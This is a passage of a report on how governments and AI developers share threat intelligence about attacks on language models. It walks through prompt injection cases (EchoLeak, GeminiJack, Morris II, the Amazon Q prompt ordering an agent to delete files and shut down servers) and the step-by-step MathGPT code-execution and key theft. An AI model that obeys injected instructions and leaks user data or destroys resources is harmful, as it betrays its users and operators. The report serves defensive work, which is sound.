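# Threat Intelligence Sharing Between Governments and AI Developers

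## What is threat intelligence, and what would it cover for AI models?

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, in a form that defenders can act on. Companies and governments have shared it for decades to protect computer networks, mostly as warnings. For example, a bank that finds malicious software on its machines tells a government agency or an industry group, and other banks then search their own machines for it. AI developers, the companies that train models such as GPT or Claude, face rather different attacks. Attackers write prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse, hide instructions in documents it reads, or send it large numbers of questions and use the answers to build a copy. Whether existing channels can carry warnings about these attacks depends first on what the warnings would contain.

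### Indicators, techniques and pooling

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes threat information from threat intelligence in its guide to sharing them. Threat information is anything related to a threat that might help an organisation protect itself or notice an attacker. It becomes intelligence once someone has analysed it, combined it with other reports or added enough context for a decision. For example, a list of ten thousand suspicious internet addresses is information. If an analyst adds that one criminal group used forty of them against hospitals last month, the list becomes intelligence, because a hospital's security team now knows which addresses to block first.

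An indicator is a specific trace of an attack. NIST's examples include the internet address of a server that controls infected machines, the subject line of a malicious email, and a file hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. A technique is a general method, such as emailing staff an attachment that installs malicious software, and it can leave many different indicators. Security software can match indicators automatically, but they quickly become outdated because an attacker can rewrite a subject line in seconds, and changing one byte of a file gives it a new hash. Attackers would find it much harder to give up email as a way in, so a description of the technique stays useful for longer, although a person usually has to turn it into a defence.

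The gap is wider still for language models. The nearest thing to a file hash is an exact string of text, and anyone can rephrase text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), describes families of methods for getting past a model's refusals. A user may ask the model to play a character, encode the request, translate it into a language that safety training covered thinly, or work up to it through several harmless-looking messages. A filter that blocks one role-play script may well miss a paraphrase of it.

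Defenders share information because no single organisation sees a whole campaign. Sharing allows, in NIST's phrase, "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Firms in the same industry tend to run similar systems and attract the same attackers, so an attack on one has a fair chance of hitting another soon. Defenders can also compare several reports of the same attack to correct errors. A firm that acts on a warning also protects other firms a little, since the attack has fewer places to spread from.

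Much of this reasoning carries over to AI models. Vassilev and colleagues note that the same methods for getting around safeguards often work on different kinds of models, and that researchers have computed attack strings on models with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces) and then used them successfully against closed commercial models. Other attacks work only on one model in one setting. A developer who hears about a jailbreak of a competitor's model therefore has good reason to test it on its own model, though it may not work there.

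The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the recipient can do with a warning. A network administrator can block an address in minutes, but AI developers may have no complete fix. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) reports the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that one major class of attack on language models may never go away completely, because the models have no built-in way to tell data from instructions. McHugh works for a company that sells AI security, but Vassilev and colleagues largely agree. They find that current defences do not fully protect against hidden instructions, and advise designers to assume that such attacks will sometimes succeed. After a warning, a developer may watch for a pattern, ban some accounts or restrict what a model can access, but the underlying weakness may remain.

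### The agencies and the companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that warns American organisations about cyber attacks. CISA describes itself on its *Artificial Intelligence* page as the nation's cyber defence agency and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. Its plans for AI include protecting AI systems from cyber threats and protecting infrastructure from attackers who use AI.

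The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence from communications and helps defend national security systems and military contractors. It launched an Artificial Intelligence Security Center as part of its cybersecurity work, with the stated goal of defending the nation's AI.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of NIST in the Commerce Department that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its new official name, also the title of its NIST web page, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but this report uses the older abbreviation throughout. CAISI is the industry's primary US government contact for testing and related research, and it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

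Britain divides the work in a similar way. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on cyber attacks, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models. Xander Davies, a UK AISI researcher, co-wrote the NIST taxonomy.

Companies also warn each other without going through an agency. Firms in one sector, such as finance or health care, exchange threat information through a member organisation called an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. NIST lists ISACs among the regular sources of security alerts, along with government teams, commercial security firms and independent researchers.

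The term "AI developer" covers several kinds of company. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on top of it. A weakness in one model can therefore affect many products, and the company that connected the model to a customer's mailbox may be better placed to act on a warning than the company that trained it. A developer that hosts its own model can log queries and close accounts, but once it has released the weights for anyone to download, it can neither see how people use the copies nor change them.

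### Four kinds of attack

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals are familiar from ordinary computer security: stopping other people from using a system, making it do something other than its job, and getting restricted information out of it. For generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, such as those meant to stop it from producing output that could harm others.

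A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The taxonomy classifies it as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and only needs to be able to send it queries.

Prompt injection exploits how applications assemble a model's input. The designer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the system has fetched all arrive as one stretch of text, with no separate channel for commands. An attacker who controls one of those documents can write instructions into it, and the model may follow them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions, whereas an indirect attack comes from a third party and the victim is often the user. The indirect kind is more worrying for anyone who lets a model read the open web, so "prompt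 injection" without an adjective will refer to it from here on.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the data on which a developer trains a model. Developers gather text from all over the internet, sometimes from published lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on such a list and replace its contents. The poisoned data can, for example, make a secret word work as a jailbreak whenever a user includes it. Poisoning can also affect threat intelligence services that accept reports from many contributors. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal service then misclassified that family.

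Model copying, also called a distillation attack, means querying a model at scale to train another on its answers. NIST's closest term is model extraction, which fits only partly. Vassilev and colleagues define extraction as an attempt to learn details of a model's architecture or its parameters, and they cite an experiment that recovered a few such details from commercial language models through queries alone. A copier does not need those details, only a large supply of good answers, which the developer's ordinary service provides. Developers can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that a motivated attacker with money can get around both measures.

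### Three cases

Three examples make the differences easier to follow.

In case A, a web page contains an instruction that human visitors cannot see. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools such as a browser or a mailbox, reads the page while working on a task for its user. It mistakes the hidden text for a command and sends some of the user's private data to an address the attacker controls. Researchers have demonstrated a very similar attack, known as EchoLeak. As McHugh describes it, the attack used a long email to a user of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The email repeated its instructions under many different headings, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. Copilot then leaked data it already had permission to read, via an image request that passed through one of Microsoft's own servers. EchoLeak has an entry in the CVE list, the public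 register of software flaws, so the existing system already includes at least one attack of this type.

In case B, a user discovers that a certain way of phrasing requests gets a model to help with something it should refuse, such as making a weapon. The pattern works with many wordings. The user has a valid account and types into the developer's normal interface, so nobody has broken into a computer or stolen a password. Any damage happens elsewhere, when the user acts on the answer.

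Case C is a network of accounts that queries a model in order to copy it. Any one account may look like an ordinary busy customer. The operation can be seen only when somebody notices that hundreds of accounts share a payment method or a set of internet addresses, or divide topics among themselves in a suspiciously regular way. This harms the developer, because a competitor gets much of the benefit of an expensive model while paying only for its answers.

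The definition of a cyber threat in NIST's sharing guide covers events that could cause harm through an information system by unauthorised access, by the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or by denial of service. Case A fits comfortably, since private data goes to someone with no right to it. It also leaves conventional indicators, such as the attacker's web address. Case C leaves plenty of indicators too, but whether it counts as a threat is debatable, because the developer was willing to sell each answer the operators received, even though they may have lied about who they are.

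Case B fits worst. The definition was written with computers and files in mind, so it is a stretch to say that the user gained unauthorised access to a capability. The indicators are poor too, because a list of exact phrasings goes out of date as soon as someone rewords them. A sharing system that handled A and C well could still have no category for B, which is the case where the harm might fall on people who have never used the model.

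### The 2023 commitment and the two directions of flow

This kind of information sharing became an explicit promise in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the US government. In the second of the eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "work toward information sharing" with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". That last phrase describes case B almost exactly, and it applies even if nobody has breached a computer.

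The promise is loose, though. Companies agreed to establish or join a "forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and best practices. The text mentions exchanging information about threats only as something the forum "can facilitate", and it sets no deadline or format and names no recipient in government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the signatories did. On the public evidence, their record across all eight commitments is mixed. The commitments outlasted the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded.

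Developers and governments can each share information with the other. A developer can report what only it sees: the prompts that got past its model's refusals, the accounts that sent them, and signs that many accounts have one owner. An agency that hears from several developers can work out whether they face the same campaign. Some developers already work with government. In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release and research AI security. Testing a model differs from receiving reports of attacks on it, but the agreements give the two sides a reason to talk regularly.

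In the other direction, a government can tell developers what it has learned from intelligence work, criminal investigations or other victims, such as who is behind the accounts in case C. It can also publish general advice, such as the joint guidance the NSA (2025) released in May 2025 on securing the data that developers use to train and operate AI systems. Developers can use such advice at any time, but a warning about a live campaign has to reach the particular companies under attack in time for them to respond.

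## How does information become a CISA alert?

CISA publishes warnings under several names, which indicate roughly how urgent and detailed each document is. A notice about an ongoing attack campaign may go out incomplete because speed matters more. General advice on building secure systems takes longer because agencies in several countries often have to agree on the text.

### What CISA publishes

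An alert is a short public notice that usually describes one threat or urgent flaw and recommends a response. CISA emails alerts to anyone who subscribes. It also uses them for other announcements, such as the January release of a new document about sharing information on AI (CISA, 2025).

An advisory is longer than an alert. It normally explains how attackers got in and what they did next, lists indicators, and matches the steps of the attack to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques used against computer networks. CISA writes many advisories jointly with the FBI, the NSA or foreign agencies, each of which may hold a different part of the evidence.

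CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists software flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a number in the CVE register and users can take some clear action against it, such as installing an update. Federal civilian agencies must deal with the entries by deadlines that CISA sets. Private companies have no such duty, but the catalogue helps them decide which of many thousands of known flaws to fix first.

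Joint guidance is general advice that several agencies publish under their seals. It need not refer to any current campaign. Most of what CISA has published about the security of AI systems is joint guidance.

### One alert, part by part

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert of 30 November 2026, is a good example of the short form. It covers attackers who use AI rather than attacks on AI models, but its layout would suit either.

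The first part, "Purpose", describes the threat from agentic offensive frameworks, which are software packages whose language-model agents automatically carry out stages of a break-in. The alert calls them "super intelligence" agents, after the Trump administration's name for AI. CISA names five frameworks, including ARTEX and PentAGI, and reports many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

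Recipients use this part to decide whether the warning is relevant to them. A water utility's security team can see that it is, and can search its own records and commercial threat reports for the five names. But the team cannot work out how likely an attack is. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out that CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies were affected.

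CISA then explains that the frameworks exploit the same flaws with the same techniques as before, but let attackers work faster and try more targets. A security manager can conclude that familiar defences still work and that delaying them has become more dangerous.

The recommendations come under the heading "Actions to Take", and different people in an organisation would carry them out:

- Network administrators take equipment off the public internet where they can, install security updates, and divide the network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.
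- The staff who manage accounts introduce login methods that resist phishing and remove permissions that people and programs do not need.
- Analysts collect logs in a separate system that an intruder cannot tamper with. They watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
- Managers decide in advance who may disconnect a system during an attack, and rehearse the plan.

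The "Resources" part links to more technical material, such as an FBI notice on ARTEX, a Canadian advisory, a British alert, and posts by Google and Microsoft. The alert has no list of indicators to load into a blocking tool, so an analyst has to follow these links to look for them. In the disclaimer that follows, CISA provides the information "as is" and endorses no product, so recipients have to check that a recommendation suits their own systems before, say, disconnecting a server. At the end, CISA credits the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security as a contributor.

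An AI developer would learn fairly little from this alert about protecting its models. CISA does not identify the language models that the frameworks run on or the accounts that attackers used to access those models. If some of the frameworks run on a commercial model, its developer could protect many potential victims at once by closing the attackers' accounts, but it would need information that this alert does not contain.

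### From a developer's report to a warning

CISA depends on other organisations for much of its information. In January 2025 it published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how AI companies can report attacks and what CISA does with the reports. The reports go through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's group for working with companies and other governments. The process is voluntary at every step.

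The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through invented attacks on AI systems. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and international partners took part. The playbook's partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the main American developers at least know the process. The press release includes praise from five companies, four of which sell security products and so stood to gain from attention to the subject.

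CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes two kinds of sharing. Partners routinely pass on trends, suspicious activity, and reports they are about to publish. They also share information about particular incidents or vulnerabilities, either by emailing the JCDC or by using CISA's encrypted web form and telling their JCDC contact that they have done so. Organisations outside the group can use the same email address. CISA wants working demonstrations of flaws that are not yet widely known to go through a separate channel for vulnerability reports, because a leaked demonstration could be dangerous.

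Suppose a developer discovers case A, in which a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent leak a user's private data. The developer would start with the fact sheet's attached checklist, which has nine groups of questions. CISA accepts reports that answer only some of them. Several questions come from ordinary network security, such as those about file extensions and the behaviour of the Windows registry. Others are specific to AI and cover the model's name, version and architecture, the tools connected to it, and the outside systems it could reach. CISA also asks for the adversarial prompt and enough of the model's response to show that the attack worked.

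The three cases would produce very different reports.

| Checklist subject | Case A: hidden instruction | Case B: jailbreak | Case C: model copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer noticed | An agent sent data to an unfamiliar address | A filter or a reviewer flagged an answer | Many accounts shared payment details |
| Indicators | The web page and the receiving address | Exact wordings, which soon go out of date | Internet addresses and links between accounts |
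| Victims | The user whose data leaked | Perhaps nobody yet | The developer |
| Mitigation | Limit where the agent can send data | Retrain the model or add a filter | Close accounts and limit queries |
| Prompt and response | The hidden text and the agent's reply | The prompt and the forbidden answer | A sample of the queries and answers |

The last row is a problem for case B. To show that the jailbreak worked, the developer would have to send CISA part of the dangerous answer. If the request was about weapons, a careful developer would probably leave out most of the answer, making it harder for CISA to judge how serious the problem was.

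The developer also chooses a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) marking, which sets how widely its report may be shared. RED limits the information to its individual recipients. AMBER allows recipients to share it within their own organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves, while AMBER+STRICT excludes clients. GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, such as other security teams, but not in public. CLEAR sets no limit. The fact sheet is marked CLEAR, so anyone may copy it.

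These markings are a convention that depends on trust, and each has a drawback. If the developer marks the case A report RED, the few people who read it may be unable to tell the engineers who could block the attack. Under AMBER, those engineers can act, but CISA would need the developer's permission to put the same details in a public alert. A company worried about embarrassment may choose a strict marking at first and relax it once it has fixed the problem, and other developers might lose days as a result.

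CISA then sorts the reports and works on the important ones. According to the fact sheet, it works to "aggregate, validate, analyze, anonymize, and enrich" the data.

Aggregation means grouping related reports. If two other companies have reported the same receiving address, case A may be part of a larger campaign. To validate the report, CISA checks whether it is accurate and the activity was malicious. The checklist helps because the sender uses it to state how confident it is and whether it saw the attack itself or heard about it from someone else. When analyzing the report, CISA would try to establish how the attack works and who else is exposed. Enrichment adds context that the developer lacked, perhaps that a known criminal group has used the address before.

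CISA also removes the sender's identity, so a developer can report that its agent leaked private data, and other companies can learn from the report without finding out whose agent it was. This protects AI developers less than it protects banks, for example, because thousands of banks might have received the same malicious email, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Other developers might recognise the source from the model's architecture or the tools connected to it. To prevent this, CISA would have to remove those details too, even though they help a recipient judge whether its own system has the same weakness.

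The last stage is defensive action. CISA lists eight kinds, and partners may carry out several at once. In case A, CISA could notify other victims, share a way of detecting the hidden instruction, or work with partners against the server that received the stolen data. Publishing a threat intelligence product, such as an alert, is only one of the options. A useful report may therefore never lead to a public warning, and an outsider who counts alerts would underestimate how much sharing goes on. The fact sheet sets no time limits for any of these steps, so a developer that reports an attack has no assurance that its competitors will hear of it within days.

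### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

The playbook covers only certain kinds of attack. Its working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them.

The traditional aims of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Broadly, this means that only people entitled to information can see it, nobody tampers with data or systems, and authorised users can get access when they need it. Case A clearly meets the definition because an outsider obtains private data. Poisoning a model's training data would also count because it damages integrity.

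Case B is much harder to fit. The user takes no private data and leaves the model working normally for everybody else. A developer could argue that the jailbreak damages the model's integrity, because the model now behaves against its owner's rules. The checklist's request for adversarial prompts gives this argument some support. But the NIST taxonomy of attacks treats misuse as a separate goal from breaches of integrity, and it is doubtful that breaking a company's terms of use amounts to acting "without lawful authority". The playbook's examples include a prompt-based attack on a maths application called MathGPT, but that attacker also obtained a secret key from the computer running the application.

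A second passage in the fact sheet makes the problem worse by placing "AI safety topics", such as "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", outside the playbook's scope. CISA asks organisations to deal with these risks promptly under their own procedures. It also excludes fairness and ethics. Case B is worrying because somebody might use the model's answer to hurt people, which is the kind of risk that CISA has excluded.

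Taken literally, the exclusion would cover even a prompt injection against a hospital's AI system, because that also endangers health. CISA is very unlikely to have meant to reject such a report, since hospitals are critical infrastructure and the checklist asks about effects on critical infrastructure. The more sensible reading is that the playbook covers only cybersecurity incidents, and danger to life is not enough by itself to qualify an event. Case B still falls outside the playbook on that reading, unless CISA accepts the argument about integrity.

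NIST staff draw a similar distinction. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) adopt the playbook's definition for attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. They propose a separate category for harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a model helping someone create a biological weapon. Under this scheme, the prompt in case B might qualify as an adversarial input, which belongs to the first category, while the harm belongs to the second. Someone would still have to decide which office should receive the report.

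Case C is also split. Raunak and Cihon count model theft as an attack on AI, but they list copying a model to train a version without safeguards as misuse. They do not settle where an ordinary commercial copy belongs. The copier never gets the original model's weights, so the developer may struggle to show a breach of confidentiality, although it has clearly lost something valuable.

Another of their examples of misuse is a state that uses many accounts with an AI provider to run cyber attacks. The victims could still report the break-ins to CISA as ordinary incidents, and the investigation might reveal the jailbreak. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon could not reach CISA by this second route, because it involves no attack on a computer network.

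A developer could still send case B to CISA, which says it welcomes any information. But the developer would know less about what would happen next. It would also be less sure of its legal position, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects only what it defines as cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the playbook would receive regular updates. She left office the following week, when the administration changed, and CISA does not appear to have issued a revised edition. In October 2025, CISA's web page of AI publications still listed the playbook with no mention of a revision. In May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) described the definition as one that NIST still shared with the CISA playbook.

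NIST may fill part of the gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update its main guide to handling cyber incidents, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. It also plans to examine what AI companies need in order to share and report information. The second part would add case B to official guidance, but would not, on its own, make any agency responsible for receiving the reports.

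### What governments have told AI developers so far

Most of the published material is general guidance, and much of it is written for organisations that use AI rather than those that train models. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center published with CISA and foreign partners in 2024, is for organisations that run AI systems that others developed. CISA also lists earlier guidelines on secure AI development, which are for companies that build AI systems or build products on top of them.

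The May 2025 joint guidance on AI data security covers the poisoning of training data, an attack that developers worry about. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations record where their data came from and use digital signatures, which show whether anyone has altered a file since a trusted person approved it. They also cover data drift, the gradual change in real-world data that can make a model less accurate even without an attacker. The NSA aims the guidance especially at the Defense Department, its contractors and operators of national security systems, but a commercial developer could apply most of it.

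Later guidance deals with prompt injection more directly. On 1 May 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the 30-page document makes more than 100 recommendations for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The agencies explain that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, including prompt injection, and that each connection to the web or another tool gives an attacker another place to put instructions. They advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical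 processes such as those in a power station.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices concern agents that exceed their limits without anyone instructing them to, so an agent that obeys a prompt injection falls outside the main definition.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained the weakness behind prompt injection in more detail by comparing the attack with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by marking which part of a query is data, so that the database never treats it as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, so the Centre advises designers to limit the damage, for example by withholding powerful tools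 from a model while it reads text from untrusted sources. This advice is practical for case A, but it does not identify who is using the technique or whom they have targeted.

CVE records are more specific than any of this guidance. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product, so the vendor, its customers and the makers of security software know they are referring to the same one. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, has a CVE number. The exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue also includes AI software. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run their own code on it without logging in. This was an ordinary software flaw that attackers could exploit without manipulating a language model, and users could fix it by installing a new version.

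Jailbreaks fit this system poorly. If one style of request gets past the safeguards of five companies' models, it is hard to say which product has the flaw or which version fixes it. Customers of a hosted model also have no update to install, because the developer makes any change on its own servers. The catalogue's main tool, a deadline for installing a fix, would not apply.

As far as public reporting shows, CISA had not issued an alert describing a particular jailbreak or prompt-injection technique by early December 2026. The November alert on offensive frameworks concerned break-ins at ordinary networks. CISA could have shared such a technique privately with its partners, under a marking that barred public release.

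The nearest public equivalent is a report on prompt injection from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that also runs an ISAC for state and local governments. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) summarises the report. State governments have good reason to take an interest, since in a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82 per cent said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

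The Center describes several attacks in enough detail for a developer to learn from them. In one demonstration, very close to case A, a coding assistant read a documentation page that contained hidden instructions, then sent pieces of code and data about a cloud-service key to an outside address. A rule that allowed only approved destinations did not help, because the assistant's default settings approved the service at that address. After reading this, a developer could check its own list of approved services, even without seeing the exact hidden text.

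In July 2025, an update to Amazon's Q coding extension reached users with a prompt instructing the AI agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove data from the cloud. Amazon Web Services released a patch and a security bulletin two days later. The case suited the existing system well because the malicious prompt was in a particular version of the program, which users could replace.

In the GeminiJack attack, shared documents and calendar entries contained instructions that caused Google's search tool for businesses to send data to an outside server when it retrieved them. Google responded by separating two of its products, Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise. Help Net Security also describes Morris II, a demonstration in which an email assistant stored a malicious prompt and copied it into new emails, along with sensitive information. Other developers could test for the same weakness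 if they knew how the parts of each system fitted together.

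## How can an attack made of words be described for other defenders?

A developer that wants to warn others about a malicious prompt can send the exact text, describe the method behind it, or do both. Network defenders have long faced the same choice.

### The pyramid of pain

The security analyst David Bianco ranked what defenders can detect by how much trouble detecting it causes the attacker. In FireEye's slides *The Pyramid of Pain* (2014), he put file hashes at the bottom and the attacker's techniques at the top. Information about the upper levels is more useful but harder to get. The last column of the table, added to Bianco's scheme, gives rough equivalents for attacks on language models.

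| Level, from the bottom | What the attacker must do once defenders detect it | Rough equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Change any part of the file | Exact text of a prompt |
| Internet address | Switch to a proxy or similar service | Address from which an account connects |
| Domain name | Register another, usually for a fee | Site that hosts a hidden instruction |
| Traces on a network or machine | Find and remove the distinctive habit | Unusual sequence of actions by an agent |
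| Tool | Build or find another and learn to use it | Program that generates or sends prompts |
| Techniques | Learn a new way of working | Method, such as role-play or hidden commands |

Bianco had a low opinion of the bottom levels. He called hashes "probably the least useful type of indicators" and thought it trivial for an attacker to change an internet address. A prompt therefore differs from these older indicators only in degree. Attackers may have to do a little work to replace an address written into malicious software, but they can reword a prompt with almost no effort, and another language model can do it for them. They do have to check that the new wording still works, because models respond unpredictably, but that may take only a few queries.

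Prompts differ more from malware in the middle of the pyramid. Bianco describes a team that kept encountering the same malicious tool for over a year. The attackers could easily change how the tool communicated over the network, but one distinctive function never changed, and the team eventually learned to detect that function. A jailbreak typed by hand may have no such component. In case B, the developer has the words, the account and the general method, with little in between.

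Sharing a technique is still more useful than sharing a string, but blocking one may set back a jailbreaker less than a network intruder. Bianco's argument depends on how hard it is for attackers to learn a new technique, and jailbreakers can often copy one from the internet. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) mentions a user of the social network X, known as Pliny the Prompter, who repeatedly demonstrates jailbreaks of the latest models and has published a collection of methods.

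Defenders can look for something that every version of an attack has in common. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) sets out a procedure for doing this with attacks on computers and networks. Analysts first find events that occur however an attacker carries out a technique. They then choose the events most specific to malicious behaviour and add exceptions for legitimate activity. The exceptions must rely on details that are hard for an attacker to change, or the attacker can use them to avoid detection.

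In case A, the constant event might be an agent reading an untrusted page and then sending private data to an address that its user never mentioned. A rule against that sequence would catch many wordings, but it would also interrupt some legitimate tasks, so the developer might add an exception for approved services. Attackers could exploit that exception, as in EchoLeak, where the stolen data left through a Microsoft server that Copilot's security policy allowed. In case B, the most stable sign may be the forbidden answer, because the attacker wants that answer whatever the prompt looks like.

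### How MITRE ATLAS names attacks

A shared name lets two companies tell that they have seen the same method. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, maintains two catalogues of such names: ATT&CK, which CISA's advisories use, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0051.000 for direct prompt injection.

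The September 2025 edition of MITRE ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to its *Updates* (2025). It also introduced three levels of evidence. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic exercise, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. A developer with little time can start with the realized techniques.

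MITRE has had to revise the catalogue quickly. In the same edition, it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and added a technique for stealing data through an agent's tools, which fits case A closely. Anyone comparing reports from different years has to keep track of such changes. Liaghati and Baker (2024) invited contributions to a "bi-annual major update", but MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes this move and reports that the latest phase of work produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies, and the first ATLAS report written as a rapid response to an emerging incident.

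ATLAS has a technique called "LLM Jailbreak", so a developer can label case B even though CISA's playbook may not cover it. Case C is harder to label. One ATLAS technique covers access to a model through its query interface, but every paying customer has that access.

The case studies show how several techniques fit together. *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration*, an ATLAS record republished on the independent site PromptRiskDB, describes an attack much like case A. Researchers showed that a malicious prompt on a public website could make ChatGPT display an image whose web address secretly contained the user's conversation. The record labels this an exercise, so recipients know it was a demonstration.

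MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among the older catalogue's additions for October 2026. An analyst describing an agent that steals files and then attacks a network may need labels from both catalogues.

### The MathGPT example

CISA's playbook uses the January 2023 attack on MathGPT to show what a report might contain. MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic, so the application had it write a short program for each question, then ran the program and displayed the answer. PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* reproduces the ATLAS record, which names Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp as the attacker and classifies the attack as an exercise.

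The record assigns each step to a tactic:

1. **AI model access:** Stumpp tried various prompts and began to suspect that the application ran whatever code GPT-3 wrote.
2. **Execution:** He wrote prompts to test whether he could override the application's instructions.
3. **AI attack staging:** A harmless request to print a greeting confirmed that he could.
4. **Execution:** He could now run code of his own choosing by getting the model to write it.
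5. **Credential access:** He made the application display settings from its host computer, including the secret key that gave it access to GPT-3.
6. **Impact:** With the key, he could have used up the owner's query budget and run up a bill. Another prompt set off a calculation that never ended, and the application stopped responding until its server restarted.

The full record has nine steps because it also includes reconnaissance and initial access. MITRE reports that the vulnerabilities were fixed after disclosure. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, also mentions rotating the key, which means replacing it so a stolen copy no longer works.

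Much of CISA's checklist is easy to answer for this attack. The owner could name the model and the tool connected to it, supply the prompts and responses, and describe the damage. Other questions are harder. A company that rents a model through a query interface usually knows little about its architecture. Stumpp's account also covers only his own actions, so the owner would need its logs to find out whether somebody else had already taken the key, and it might prefer not to share the answer.

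Applying the ATLAS labels also takes judgement. The playbook places the prompt injection under initial access, while the version on PromptRiskDB places it under execution. Both choices are reasonable, since the prompt was Stumpp's way into the application and also made it run his code. But an analyst who searched a database for only one of those tactics could miss a report filed under the other.

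Other defenders would learn more from the design mistake than from Stumpp's exact wording, which would be of little use to them. The mistake was to run code written by a model where that code could read a secret key. A company could check its own products for the same mistake without seeing any of his prompts.

### Breaking a prompt injection into parts

A label such as "prompt injection" covers so many attacks that a developer would not know what to test. McHugh observes that security researchers usually explain a software exploit by its parts but explain a prompt injection by quoting it. His 2026 framework divides a prompt injection into seven components. Five are parts of the malicious content, and the other two are how that content reaches the AI model and how the results get back to the attacker.

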